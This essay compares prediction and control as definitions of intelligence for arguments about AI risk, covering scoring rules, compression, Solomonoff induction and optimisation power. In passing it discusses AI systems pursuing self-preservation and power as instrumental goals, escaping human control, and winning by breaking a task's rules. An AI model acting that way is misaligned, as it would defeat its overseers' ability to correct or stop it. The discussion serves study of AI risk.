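# Prediction or control: which notion of intelligence matters for AI risk

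## What it means to predict and what it means to control

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, but most technical proposals measure either prediction or control, also called steering. Prediction is how much probability a system assigns in advance to what it then observes. Control is how much a system's choice of actions makes some outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be. Everyday speech calls both "intelligence", perhaps because the two abilities so often occur together in people.

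Prediction and control are easier to separate in machines, and that matters for a well-known argument that advanced AI is dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he takes intelligence to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He argues that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal gives the system reason to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying in existence. The more intelligent the system is, the more likely it is to recognise such reasons and act on them.

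Bostrom's definition combines two abilities in one phrase. If intelligence is only skill at prediction, we still need to explain why a system that predicts better should also achieve its goals more often. If intelligence is skill at control, more intelligence means more power almost by definition, and the remaining question is whether AI systems are becoming more intelligent in that sense.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into both problems in one conversation, which he recalls in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and was told that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping. He conceded that he had more or less defined power. The obvious alternative was skill with abstract concepts, but that is only loosely connected with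 power: "The physicists are not running the world." One reader objected that Patel was comparing individual people, whereas thousands of near-identical copies of one AI could pursue their goals together. This is a fair point about AI, but it doesn't settle which ability the copies would need.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a related complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat intelligence as prediction plus steering. According to the article, that definition merges understanding with acting and so builds the book's conclusion into its premise. This would be a decisive objection if Yudkowsky and Soares relied only on the definition, but they also argue that very good prediction itself requires planning. That is a claim about how minds work, and it could be true or false under any definition of intelligence.

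"Power" also needs a careful definition, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that few versions of the argument discuss it at any length. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which contains a leading theorem on the subject, treats power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so having money increases a person's power and being physically restrained reduces it. The paper represents "highly intelligent agents" by optimal policies, meaning systems that already choose the best available action for their goals. Intelligence and power are therefore both measures of control in the theorem, which leaves open what a system gains by predicting well.

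### Observing, acting, observing again

Prediction and control are both abilities of a system that exchanges signals with its surroundings. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses the usual picture of such a system from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from a numerical score for its behaviour. The environment sends the system, called the agent, an observation. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Each new observation may depend on everything the two have exchanged so far, which Legg and Hutter call the history.

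A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on the history. For example, a policy might be to switch the heater on with probability 1 when the reading is 17 °C. A reward is a number that comes with each observation and measures how good the situation is. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the reward is 0 for "cold", 0.3 for "hot" and 1 for "warm".

A goal is what the agent's actions aim at. In this framework, it is always to collect as much reward as possible, but it also includes how far ahead to count that reward. Suppose one policy earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 in each round after that. The first policy is ahead after 100 rounds, with a total of 90 to the second's 36, but the second is ahead after 1,000 rounds, with 936 to the first's 900.

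Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the chance of exactly one head is 1/2, and the chances of none and two are 1/4 each, so always guessing "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round, while always guessing "two" earns 25. If each coin instead lands heads 80 percent of the time, a good player notices the bias and switches to "two", which is then correct in 64 percent of rounds.

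However, the player's guesses never move a coin. They change only the payout, so the game tests only prediction, even though it scores players by reward, as a test of control would. A high reward on a test like this is poor evidence that a system could change anything outside the test.

A world model is an internal prediction of how the environment changes in response to actions. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) divides it into two parts. One describes which states of the world produce which observations, and the other describes how actions move the world from state to state. A very small world model might predict only that a room will be above 19 °C in ten minutes with probability 0.9 if the heater is on and 0.2 if it is off. The difference of 0.7 measures how useful the switch is to somebody who wants a warm room.

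A forecaster who only observes doesn't need numbers of that sort. In Levine's example, seeing smoke raises the probability of fire, but switching on a smoke machine does not, and a person who had only observed smoke and fire together might not know the difference.

### Scores for prediction, and a measure of influence

A prediction is a set of probabilities. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to a blue sky expects blue on about 80 of 100 such mornings. The standard score, log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. In base 2 the unit is the bit. A forecaster who gave 0.8 to the true outcome loses 0.32 bits, one who gave it 0.5 loses 1 bit, and one who gave it 0.2 loses 2.32 bits.

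The logarithm avoids a problem that a simpler scoring rule has. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine rewarding an AI in direct proportion to the probability it gave to the truth. Suppose that an event happens 80 percent of the time. An AI that honestly reports a probability of 0.8 that the event will happen and 0.2 that it won't earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (They print 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) An AI that claims to be certain the event will happen earns 0.8 on average, so the rule rewards overconfidence.

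Log loss reverses the incentive. The honest forecaster now loses 0.72 bits on average, one who claims 99 percent loses about 1.34, and one who claims certainty incurs an infinite loss the first time the event fails to happen. Yudkowsky and Soares add a second reason to use log loss: only the logarithm gives the same total however one divides up the question. If a forecaster gives 0.8 to a blue sky and 0.5 to dry ground given a blue sky, and both turn out true, the losses are 0.32 and 1 bit. Scoring the combination at its joint probability of 0.4 gives the same total of 1.32 bits.

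Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has some average log loss, called the entropy: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.72 for the 80-percent event, and 1.5 for the number of heads in two fair tosses. Only loss above the entropy is due to the forecaster's error. Somebody who says "fifty-fifty" about the 80-percent event loses 1 bit on average, 0.28 more than necessary. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained to reduce log loss when assigning probabilities to the next word or fragment of a word in a text. Levine explains that this training reduces the excess loss, because the model cannot change the entropy of human writing.

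Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone sets a light switch on or off at random, with equal probability. If the lamp always matches the switch, the two share 1 bit. If it matches nine times in ten, they share 0.53 bits, and if the wire is disconnected, they share none. Because the person sets the switch first and at random, those bits measure the switch's influence on the lamp.

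Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a barometer correctly predicts the next day's weather nine times in ten, for both rainy and dry days. The barometer reading and the weather also share 0.53 bits of mutual information, but changing the reading doesn't change the weather. We therefore can't tell a good predictor from an effective switch by mutual information alone; we also have to know what causes what.

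In a loop, an agent and its environment influence each other, and the two directions of influence can be measured separately. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as, at a minimum, things that past observations influence and that act to influence future ones. It measures both influences with directed information, a version of mutual information that respects the order of events. Over any number of rounds, the information that actions carry into later observations and the information that observations carry into later actions add up exactly to the total that the two sequences share. Empowerment, one formal definition of control, is based on the information that actions carry into later observations. The information that observations carry into later actions shows that what the agent observes affects what it does. This is true even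 of a thermostat, and is much weaker than prediction.

### Prediction, control, goals and affordances

A simple thermostat is the clearest example of control without forecasting. It turns the heating on when the room falls below the set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. This keeps the room comfortable without any estimate of the temperature ten minutes from now. But it can fail when something else changes. If someone wires its output to an air conditioner instead, as Levine suggests, every drop in temperature triggers more cooling and the room gets colder.

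By contrast, a weather forecaster can have an excellent log loss and no control over the weather, because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. The forecast does affect how many people carry umbrellas. That effect is harmless when the forecast is about the weather, but much less clearly harmless when it is about the people reading it.

A chess engine both predicts and controls, within very narrow limits. Stockfish, one of the strongest, searches through positions that could arise several moves ahead and picks moves that lead towards checkmate. Yudkowsky and Soares say it steers chessboards better than any human can, whatever the opponent tries, short of turning the program off. Stockfish can't prevent a shutdown because it can only make chess moves.

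These cases differ in goals and affordances as well as in prediction and control. Affordances are the actions and channels of influence that a system's situation makes available to it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence (meaning knowledge and reasoning), goal-directedness and affordances. Skill at control is not a separate item on this list, but it is roughly what the three produce together. The thermostat is a reason to list it separately, because it controls a room with next to no knowledge.

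A system's goal is independent of how well it predicts. Levine points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. He also describes a pizza drone that drops its cargo in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The bomb drone has a terrible goal, even though its world model may be perfect. The pizza drone has a decent goal but a bad map, so fixing what is wrong with one drone would not fix the other.

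Judging skill at control requires knowing the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Alice, who hates pineapple on pizza, and Bob, who loves it. If each ends up with a pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice has not. Judging two weather forecasters doesn't require knowing their goals, because both are predicting the same weather.

Results can also be a misleading measure of skill, even when the goal is clear. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who hands over a $10 note for every "yes" and keeps it for every "no", but who will shoot the player for saying "yes" in the thirteenth round. A dim player who says "no" in that round survives by luck. Skill means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows. Legg and Hutter also describe a complex environment that is very hard to predict but gives full reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is perfect.

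A system's affordances limit how much it can control, however intelligent it is. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but, they write, has no affordances at all. Strictly, that is true only of total paralysis. Most people with the condition can still move their eyes, and can influence others if someone can read an eye movement as "yes". Similarly, Bengio and colleagues observe that an AI program on an isolated computer still has some affordances as long as it interacts with human operators, and that internet access gives it many more.

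Affordances can also exist without any skill. Abel and colleagues note that a car with a full tank can reach more places than one with an empty tank, and this is true even when there is no competent driver in it. Google Maps, which Reason offers as an example of a pure predictor, can forecast the length of a commute but cannot drive the car.

Prediction, goals and actions can also be handled separately. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes using the learned part of a system to predict, and leaving goals and actions to people or to ordinary program code that people can inspect. Legg and Hutter thought that intelligence without any objective would be "of no practical consequence". That seems to overlook predictors whose answers other people can use. Farmers, for example, plan around weather forecasts even though the weather service isn't trying to change the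 weather.

When contrasted with prediction, "control" means an AI system's own influence on the world. In AI safety, the word can also mean human oversight. When Bengio and colleagues warn of a "loss of human control", they mean that people might lose the ability to direct or stop an AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the word in the same way in an essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), where they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. A system could have a great deal of influence on the world even if people kept every means of switching it off.

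The remaining disagreements are about how prediction and control depend on each other. Does a system have to predict well to control well, or can it get far by reacting without predicting, as a thermostat does? Is good prediction enough to give a system control, or does control require something more? Could training a system to predict better and better also give it influence over the world that nobody asked for? And which of the two abilities explains why an AI might seek power, or why it might be dangerous if it did?

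## The case for defining intelligence as prediction

People who define intelligence as prediction usually start from data compression, which means rewriting a file in fewer bits so that a computer can later restore it exactly. A file can be compressed only if it contains regularities, and anyone who knows those regularities could predict parts of the file. In the strongest version of this view, compression and prediction are the same task with the same ideal solution, and a system gets close to that solution only by learning everything that can be learned from its data.

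### Why compressing and predicting are one task

A good code uses few bits for common symbols and many for rare ones. The best length for a symbol with probability p is about −log2 p bits, which is also the log loss of a forecaster who gave that symbol probability p.

Suppose a source emits the letter A 90 percent of the time and B otherwise. A model with the right probabilities uses 0.152 bits for each A and 3.32 for each B, so 1,000 letters take about 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32 = 469 bits. A model that treats the source as a fair coin uses one bit per letter, or 1,000 in all. A model that gives A a probability of 99 percent uses about 677 bits, because each B takes 6.64. A model that swaps the right probabilities, giving A 10 percent and B 90 percent, uses about 3,005 bits, so its compressed file is three times as long as the fair-coin model's.

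A single letter can't be stored in 0.152 of a bit, but arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the whole message at once. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The encoder starts with the range of numbers between 0 and 1 and gives each possible first letter a share in proportion to its probability. It then divides the actual first letter's share in the same way for the second letter, and so on. Under the 90-percent model, the message AAB ends up with the range from 0.729 to 0.81, which has a width of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Five binary digits are enough to identify a number in that range, and a receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover AAB. Rounding adds at most two bits to the whole message, however long it is, so almost all of a long file's length is log loss.

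A compressor can also be turned into a predictor by appending each possible next symbol to the file and measuring how much longer the compressed version gets. If an A adds one bit and a B adds three, the implied probability of A is four times that of B, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, to continue half-finished images in this way. The results were very noisy because gzip is a poor predictor of images.

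### The ideal predictor

The 469-bit figure depends on already knowing the right probabilities. In most interesting cases nobody knows them, and the theory of ideal prediction describes how to predict without them.

The case begins with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string on a chosen reference machine. A million alternating 1s and 0s have low complexity because a short loop prints them. So do the first million binary digits of π, even though they look patternless. Such strings are rare. A counting argument in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) implies that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself. The rest have no pattern that a program could use to compress them by that much.

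In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could serve as a predictor, and gives a program q of length ℓ(q) bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ(q), so that each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string x is then the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the programs assign to it:

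S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) · q(x), summed over all programs q.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the two halves of this recipe to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest. It gives the example of a man who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. The next is probably 4, but it would be 5 if someone had numbered the street with primes (counting 1 as a prime). Suppose the counting program is 10 bits long and the prime program 15. Both fit the evidence so far, so the counting program gets 32 times the weight of the prime program. If these were the only candidates, the predictor would give 4 a probability of 32/33, or about 97 percent. If the next house is number 5, the predictor drops the counting program from the sum.

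The method's guarantee follows from the fact that the sum includes every program, so S(x) is at least 2^−ℓ(q) · q(x) for any particular q. Taking logarithms shows that the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most ℓ(q) bits above that of q. If the best predictor of some source is a 10,000-bit program, the extra loss from not knowing this in advance is at most 10,000 bits, however long the sequence. Over a billion symbols, that averages at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per symbol.

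Solomonoff also bounded the errors in the probabilities themselves. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state the result for strings of 0s and 1s. The error at each step is the difference between the predicted and the true probability of a 0. The expected sum of the squared errors over an infinite sequence is at most K(μ) · ln 2 / 2, where K(μ) is the complexity of the true source μ. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the sum is at most 347. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so on average the predictor is wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times in the whole infinite sequence. The bound doesn't limit when the errors come, and it requires that some program could compute the true probabilities. This requirement is weak, because the source doesn't have to be simple or of a kind that anyone has thought of.

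### From the ideal to actual tests

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a string. The minimum description length principle avoids this search by applying the same idea to a chosen set of models. The best model is the one for which the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with it is smallest. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify the model "A appears 90 percent of the time". For 1,000 letters, 900 of them A, this model needs 10 + 469 = 479 bits, while the coin-flip model needs 1,000. For only ten letters, nine of them A, it needs 14.7 bits and the coin-flip model needs 10, so the coin-flip model remains the better choice until there is more evidence.

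In the late 1990s the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo built an intelligence test on similar foundations. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes this "C-test", in which the examinee continues a series of letters. An easy item is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the answer is g, because the series alternates between two sequences that start at a, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other going forwards two letters at a time. An item's difficulty is the length of the shortest program for the series plus the logarithm of its running time, which a computer can work out without relying on a psychologist's judgement. Hernández-Orallo also excluded any series with a rival explanation of similar complexity, so that the "right" answer depends less on the examiner's taste.

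People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test, which was encouraging because the C-test's items came from a mathematical definition that doesn't mention people. But other researchers then found that fairly simple specialised programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that tests like these probably capture only part of intelligence. Defenders reply that finding patterns also requires memory and the ability to check a hypothesis against the evidence. This is true of people, but a specialised program can apparently do well on the tests without all of these skills.

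The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter launched in 2006, is meant to make shortcuts harder by using a much richer text. Contestants compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia as far as they can within limits on computing. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the aim as "reducing the slippery concept of intelligence to hard file size numbers". He reasons that Wikipedia is a fair snapshot of human knowledge, so its best possible compressor would have to "understand" all of that knowledge. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the leading entry is a variant of CMIX, a program that combines the predictions of many neural networks one bit at a time.

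Delétang and colleagues tested whether large language models were already good general compressors. They connected Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) trained mainly on text, to an arithmetic coder. Together, the two shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of its original size, against 32.3 percent for gzip. Wikipedia was part of Chinchilla's training data, though, so some of this compression may come from memorisation. The results for images and speech were more surprising. The paper's abstract reports 43.4 percent for image patches and 16.4 percent for recorded speech, while its results table gives 48.0 and 21.0 percent. By either set of figures, Chinchilla compressed better than the specialised formats PNG (58.5 percent for images) and FLAC (30.3 percent for speech).

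A small network of the same general kind, which Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia, compressed text to 17 percent of its original size but made image files more than twice as large. The large model's breadth therefore wasn't automatic. Restoring the files also requires the model, and at two bytes per parameter Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. If we count the model, the compressed gigabyte is about 14,000 percent of its original size. Under the minimum description length principle, we would reject Chinchilla as a model of one gigabyte of text, because its size would be justified only over terabytes.

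Neural networks have since become the best lossless compressors of text, images and driving video, according to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), inspired by the Hutter Prize, applies the idea to reasoning puzzles, using a neural network to approximate the ideal compressor. Language models that compress text better also tend to score higher on benchmarks.

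### What a limited observer can learn

Kolmogorov complexity is an awkward basis for a theory of intelligence because it is highest for random noise, from which there is nothing to learn. It also ignores how long a program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues argue that this is why the classical theory has trouble explaining a system such as AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned to play better than any human. The rules and training procedure are short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained system contains almost no information, even though it stores megabytes of strategy.

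Their alternative, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed number of steps, the definition selects the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected log loss of the data under it. The length of that program is the epiplexity, and the remaining log loss is the "time-bounded entropy", the part that still looks random to this observer. The area between a neural network's training loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. If the loss drops at once or never drops, the network has learned little, while a long, substantial decline means that it has learned a lot.

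Finzi and colleagues tried this on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the pattern is regular, and the models learned it almost immediately. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling as the researchers used more computing power, and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes them.

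The same approach helps answer the common objection that a model trained to predict human writing can learn nothing beyond what the writers knew. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has pointed out that to predict the murderer's name near the end of a mystery novel, a model has to work out from the clues who did it, even though the novelist may have picked the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards. Finzi and colleagues built an artificial version of this situation. A program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities and showed the model only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing part from the sequence, which the generating program never does.

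Work on epiplexity also exposes a weakness in log loss as a measure of what a system knows. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Records that start with the final position are harder to predict, and the models trained on them finished with a higher loss. Yet after some further training, these models matched the others at chess puzzles and did clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This shows that we can't judge a system's knowledge from its loss without considering what predicting its data required. It doesn't show that a better predictor of the same data can know less, because the two groups were not predicting quite the same thing.

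Text had more epiplexity than images for the same amount of compute, which may partly explain why training on text transfers so widely. In one image collection, more than 99 percent of the information was unpredictable detail about individual pixels. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyses an approximation of epiplexity as a training objective. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to it.

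### Why a prediction score might matter for risk

A prediction score doesn't depend on anyone's goals, unlike a judgement of how well someone steered. This is an advantage when examining an AI whose goals are unknown or may change after someone gives it a new job.

The argument also holds that every plan draws on predictions. According to Hutter, intelligent actions depend on informed decisions, good decisions require predictions, and predictions usually come from models learned from past observations. If a system can predict which changes to a virus would make it spread faster, or what a bank employee will do after a certain phone call, it has knowledge that an attacker would need, whether the attacker is a person or the system itself. On this view, a rising prediction score could be a warning long before anyone observes a dangerous act.

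The second point, that every kind of control needs prediction, matters most, since an objective score for something harmless would be no use as a warning. But a thermostat controls a room's temperature without forecasting anything, so at least some control needs no prediction. People who hold this view have to say that the kinds of control worth worrying about do need it.

### Objections and replies

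Proponents usually argue that the ideal is relevant to real systems, even though nobody can compute it, because those systems can approximate it. When a network's training data come from many sources, the lowest average log loss it can reach is that of a weighted mixture of those sources. Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture over every source that a program could simulate. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that stopping training slightly short of the best loss adds little error on average. Averaged over the sources, a total shortfall of η bits adds at most 0.69η to the squared error.

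In a single unusual environment, however, the damage can grow exponentially with the environment's complexity. If the ideal predictor gives an opening sequence one chance in a million, a flawed predictor could follow that opening with 10,000 coin-flip guesses and lose at most 0.01 bits on average, because the opening almost never occurs. In an environment that always starts that way, it would guess 10,000 times in a row about outcomes that may be certain. The reply therefore holds for the average score, but we can infer little from a good average about how a system would predict in a situation that was very rare in training. Li and Teng offer a partial remedy. If developers devote a tenth of the training data to a rare family of tasks, the guarantee for that family depends on that tenth and no longer on how rare the tasks were before.

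The choice of reference machine is also arbitrary. The standard answer is that any general-purpose machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for long enough data, but it can matter more than anything else for short strings, because one can always design a machine on which a chosen string has a one-bit program. Li and Teng find that the extra error of an approximate predictor may grow as 4^c, where c is the constant in bits, and this factor is about a trillion when c is only 20. I think anyone who compares actual predictors has a better answer.

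Their log losses on the same data don't depend on a reference machine. The choice of data becomes arbitrary instead, since a score on Wikipedia is weak evidence of ability at chess.

A third complaint is that log loss counts trivial and decisive bits alike. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that some wrong predictions are much worse than others, but reply that good probabilities can be used for any purpose. In their example, a patient has a 10 percent chance of cancer. Missing a cancer carries a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 with treatment and 0.1 without it (they print 0.01), so the doctor should treat even though the patient is probably healthy. With different losses, the same forecast could support a different choice.

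They also give a bound for decisions of this kind, however losses are assigned, as long as the losses have an upper limit. If the true source has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, and someone who knew it would lose a million points over a long series of decisions, then someone relying on Solomonoff's predictor would lose at most about 1.08 million.

That answers the objection for an ideal predictor, but not for a comparison between two imperfect ones. In a mystery novel with four equally likely suspects, knowing the murderer saves 2 bits. Predicting punctuation slightly better might save only 0.01 bits per word, but that adds up to 1,000 bits over 100,000 words. A model could therefore score much better than another and still do no better than chance at naming the murderer. For AI risk, the prediction that matters but barely affects the score might be whether a particular attack would work.

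The last objection is that a passive score doesn't measure the ability to act. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) raises a broader doubt. He grants that many intelligent acts come down to predicting the future, but questions whether prediction is a good description of minds far beyond ours, which might not even experience time as we do. These thoughts are speculative, as he says. He also quotes a more concrete comment from Matt Mahoney, who says that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, and that prediction doesn't seem to explain the intelligence of any of them. Evolution is the best example, since it produced wings and eyes without forecasting anything.

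Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that in a C-test the examinee's answers never change what comes next, whereas an agent whose actions have consequences also needs to plan. Defenders of the predictive definition can reply that data often include records of actions and their results, so a model that predicts laboratory notebooks well must capture something about what happens when a chemist mixes two substances. But an agent that can predict the result of any given action still has to find the right one. With ten options at each of 20 steps there are 10^20 possible plans, so even a perfect predictor has to be combined with some way of choosing which plans to examine.

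Hutter accepts this. His model of an ideal agent, AIXI, adds planning to Solomonoff's predictor. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, treat the two abilities separately. They use a form of epiplexity to measure what a system has learned about its environment, and empowerment to measure how much its actions can influence what it later observes. They note that a high score on the first measure does not guarantee that a system will achieve a goal.

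## The case for defining intelligence as control

A chess player facing Stockfish can rarely predict its next move but can be nearly certain that it will win. To people who define intelligence as control, a system looks intelligent from the outside when, like Stockfish, it keeps reaching outcomes it prefers by routes that an observer couldn't have worked out in advance. In their view, the system's knowledge matters only as far as it helps the system reach those outcomes.

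Some measures of control assess the control a system has achieved, meaning how far it has moved the world towards outcomes it prefers. Others assess the control available to it, meaning how many different outcomes it could bring about from its current situation, whatever it prefers and whether or not it acts. A surgeon who saves a patient with a penknife achieves a lot with little control available, while a sleeping billionaire is achieving nothing despite having a great deal. Both kinds of measure often use bits, so they are easy to confuse.

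### Optimisation power

The best-known measure of control achieved is optimisation power, which comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). To calculate it, rank all the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. Optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

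OP(x) = −log2 (outcomes at least as good as x ÷ all possible outcomes).

A system that gets the second-best of eight outcomes has hit a target that contains 2 of the 8, which is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the target. At 20 bits, a random choice would do as well once in 1,048,576 tries on average. Many achievements are far less likely than that to happen by chance. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need many more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

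Counting outcomes assumes they would all be equally likely without the system, which is seldom true. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review from 2023, therefore replaces the count with a baseline probability, which is the chance of doing at least this well if the system does nothing or takes some default action. An action's score is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The heater from earlier gives a 0.9 chance of a warm room when it is on and 0.2 when it is off. If "off" is the baseline, a warm room scores −log2 0.2 = 2.32 bits and a cold one scores 0, so switching the heater on scores 0.9 × 2.32 = 2.09 bits.

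Leaving it off scores 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46 bits on average, because the room sometimes warms up by itself. If outcomes are finely graded, doing nothing averages 1.44 bits. A score of two or three bits is therefore weak evidence of control, though 20 bits would be hard to explain by luck.

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) proposes scoring a system by its "lift", the increase in the probability of certain outcomes divided by their baseline probability. Doing nothing scores zero. The heater, which raises the probability of a warm room from 0.2 to 0.9, has a lift of (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 3.5, and a system that brings about a one-in-a-million outcome half the time has a lift of 499,999. The score counts only outcomes that are rare under the baseline, which a warm room is not, and also "valid", which might mean that an organism survives or that a text makes sense. Without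 the second condition, random noise would count, since it also produces improbable outcomes. But someone still has to decide what is valid, much as someone has to supply the preferences for optimisation power.

### Why "efficient" and why "cross-domain"

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as optimisation power alone. Each adjective excludes something that can score many bits of optimisation power without seeming very intelligent.

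"Efficient" excludes brute force. Natural selection has had 3.85 billion years, and Yudkowsky expects that human engineers with as much time and as many experiments would do far better. He first suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used, but later admitted that this was only a rough way of saying that resources matter. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion steps, even though the second mind used only twice the computing to reach a result that would take a random search about a trillion times as many tries. We may be able to call one system more intelligent than another only when it does better with the same resources, which would leave many pairs of systems unranked.

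The "cross-domain" requirement excludes specialists such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but couldn't pursue goals outside chess. A clever solution can also go outside the rules of a problem, as when a chess player secretly removes the opponent's queen from the board. A test that allows only legal chess moves can't detect this kind of ability, which is the kind people worry about in an advanced AI.

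Neither adjective clearly excludes wealth. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that money and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever engineers designed. That is true, but the phone is then evidence of the engineers' intelligence, not the buyer's. Counting money as a resource would be fairer, though it requires an exchange rate between money, time and computing power. Market prices provide one if the people who set them judge value well, but they don't help us judge how intelligent a whole economy is.

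### Goals and baselines

An observer who is free to choose a system's preferences can find optimisation anywhere. Thirty coin tosses produce one particular sequence out of about a billion, so if that exact sequence is taken as the coin's goal, the coin has achieved 30 bits of optimisation. To rule this out, Yudkowsky requires that assuming a goal shorten the description of what happens, much as in the minimum description length principle. Stating the coin's goal takes 30 bits, as many as stating the sequence, so assuming it does not shorten the description. By contrast, the assumption that Stockfish aims for checkmate is short to state and lets an observer correctly predict how thousands of games will end. Measuring control therefore depends on the observer's ability to predict, rather than the system's.

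The baseline is harder to justify. A reader of the 2023 review points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If we simply count possible outcomes, getting a taco scores the same in both places. If we use a separate baseline for each place, the desert taco scores more, as it should, but then most of the difficulty lies in choosing the baselines. The same reader imagines two buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, yet their scores differ enormously. This is a serious problem for a measure of skill but less of one for a measure of danger, since a button that ends the world matters even if pressing it takes little skill.

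Bits of optimisation power don't track difficulty either. If the task is to write ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours are the same, only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Yet a beginner could write the program in a few lines. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is much harder but scores fewer bits, because many more strings qualify. Yudkowsky accepts this result. For a blind search the alternating digits are the smaller target, and people find them easy only because they spot the pattern at once. He treats impressiveness as a separate notion that depends on how humans search for solutions. His reply is consistent, but it means a huge score on one task is poor evidence that the system could do anything else.

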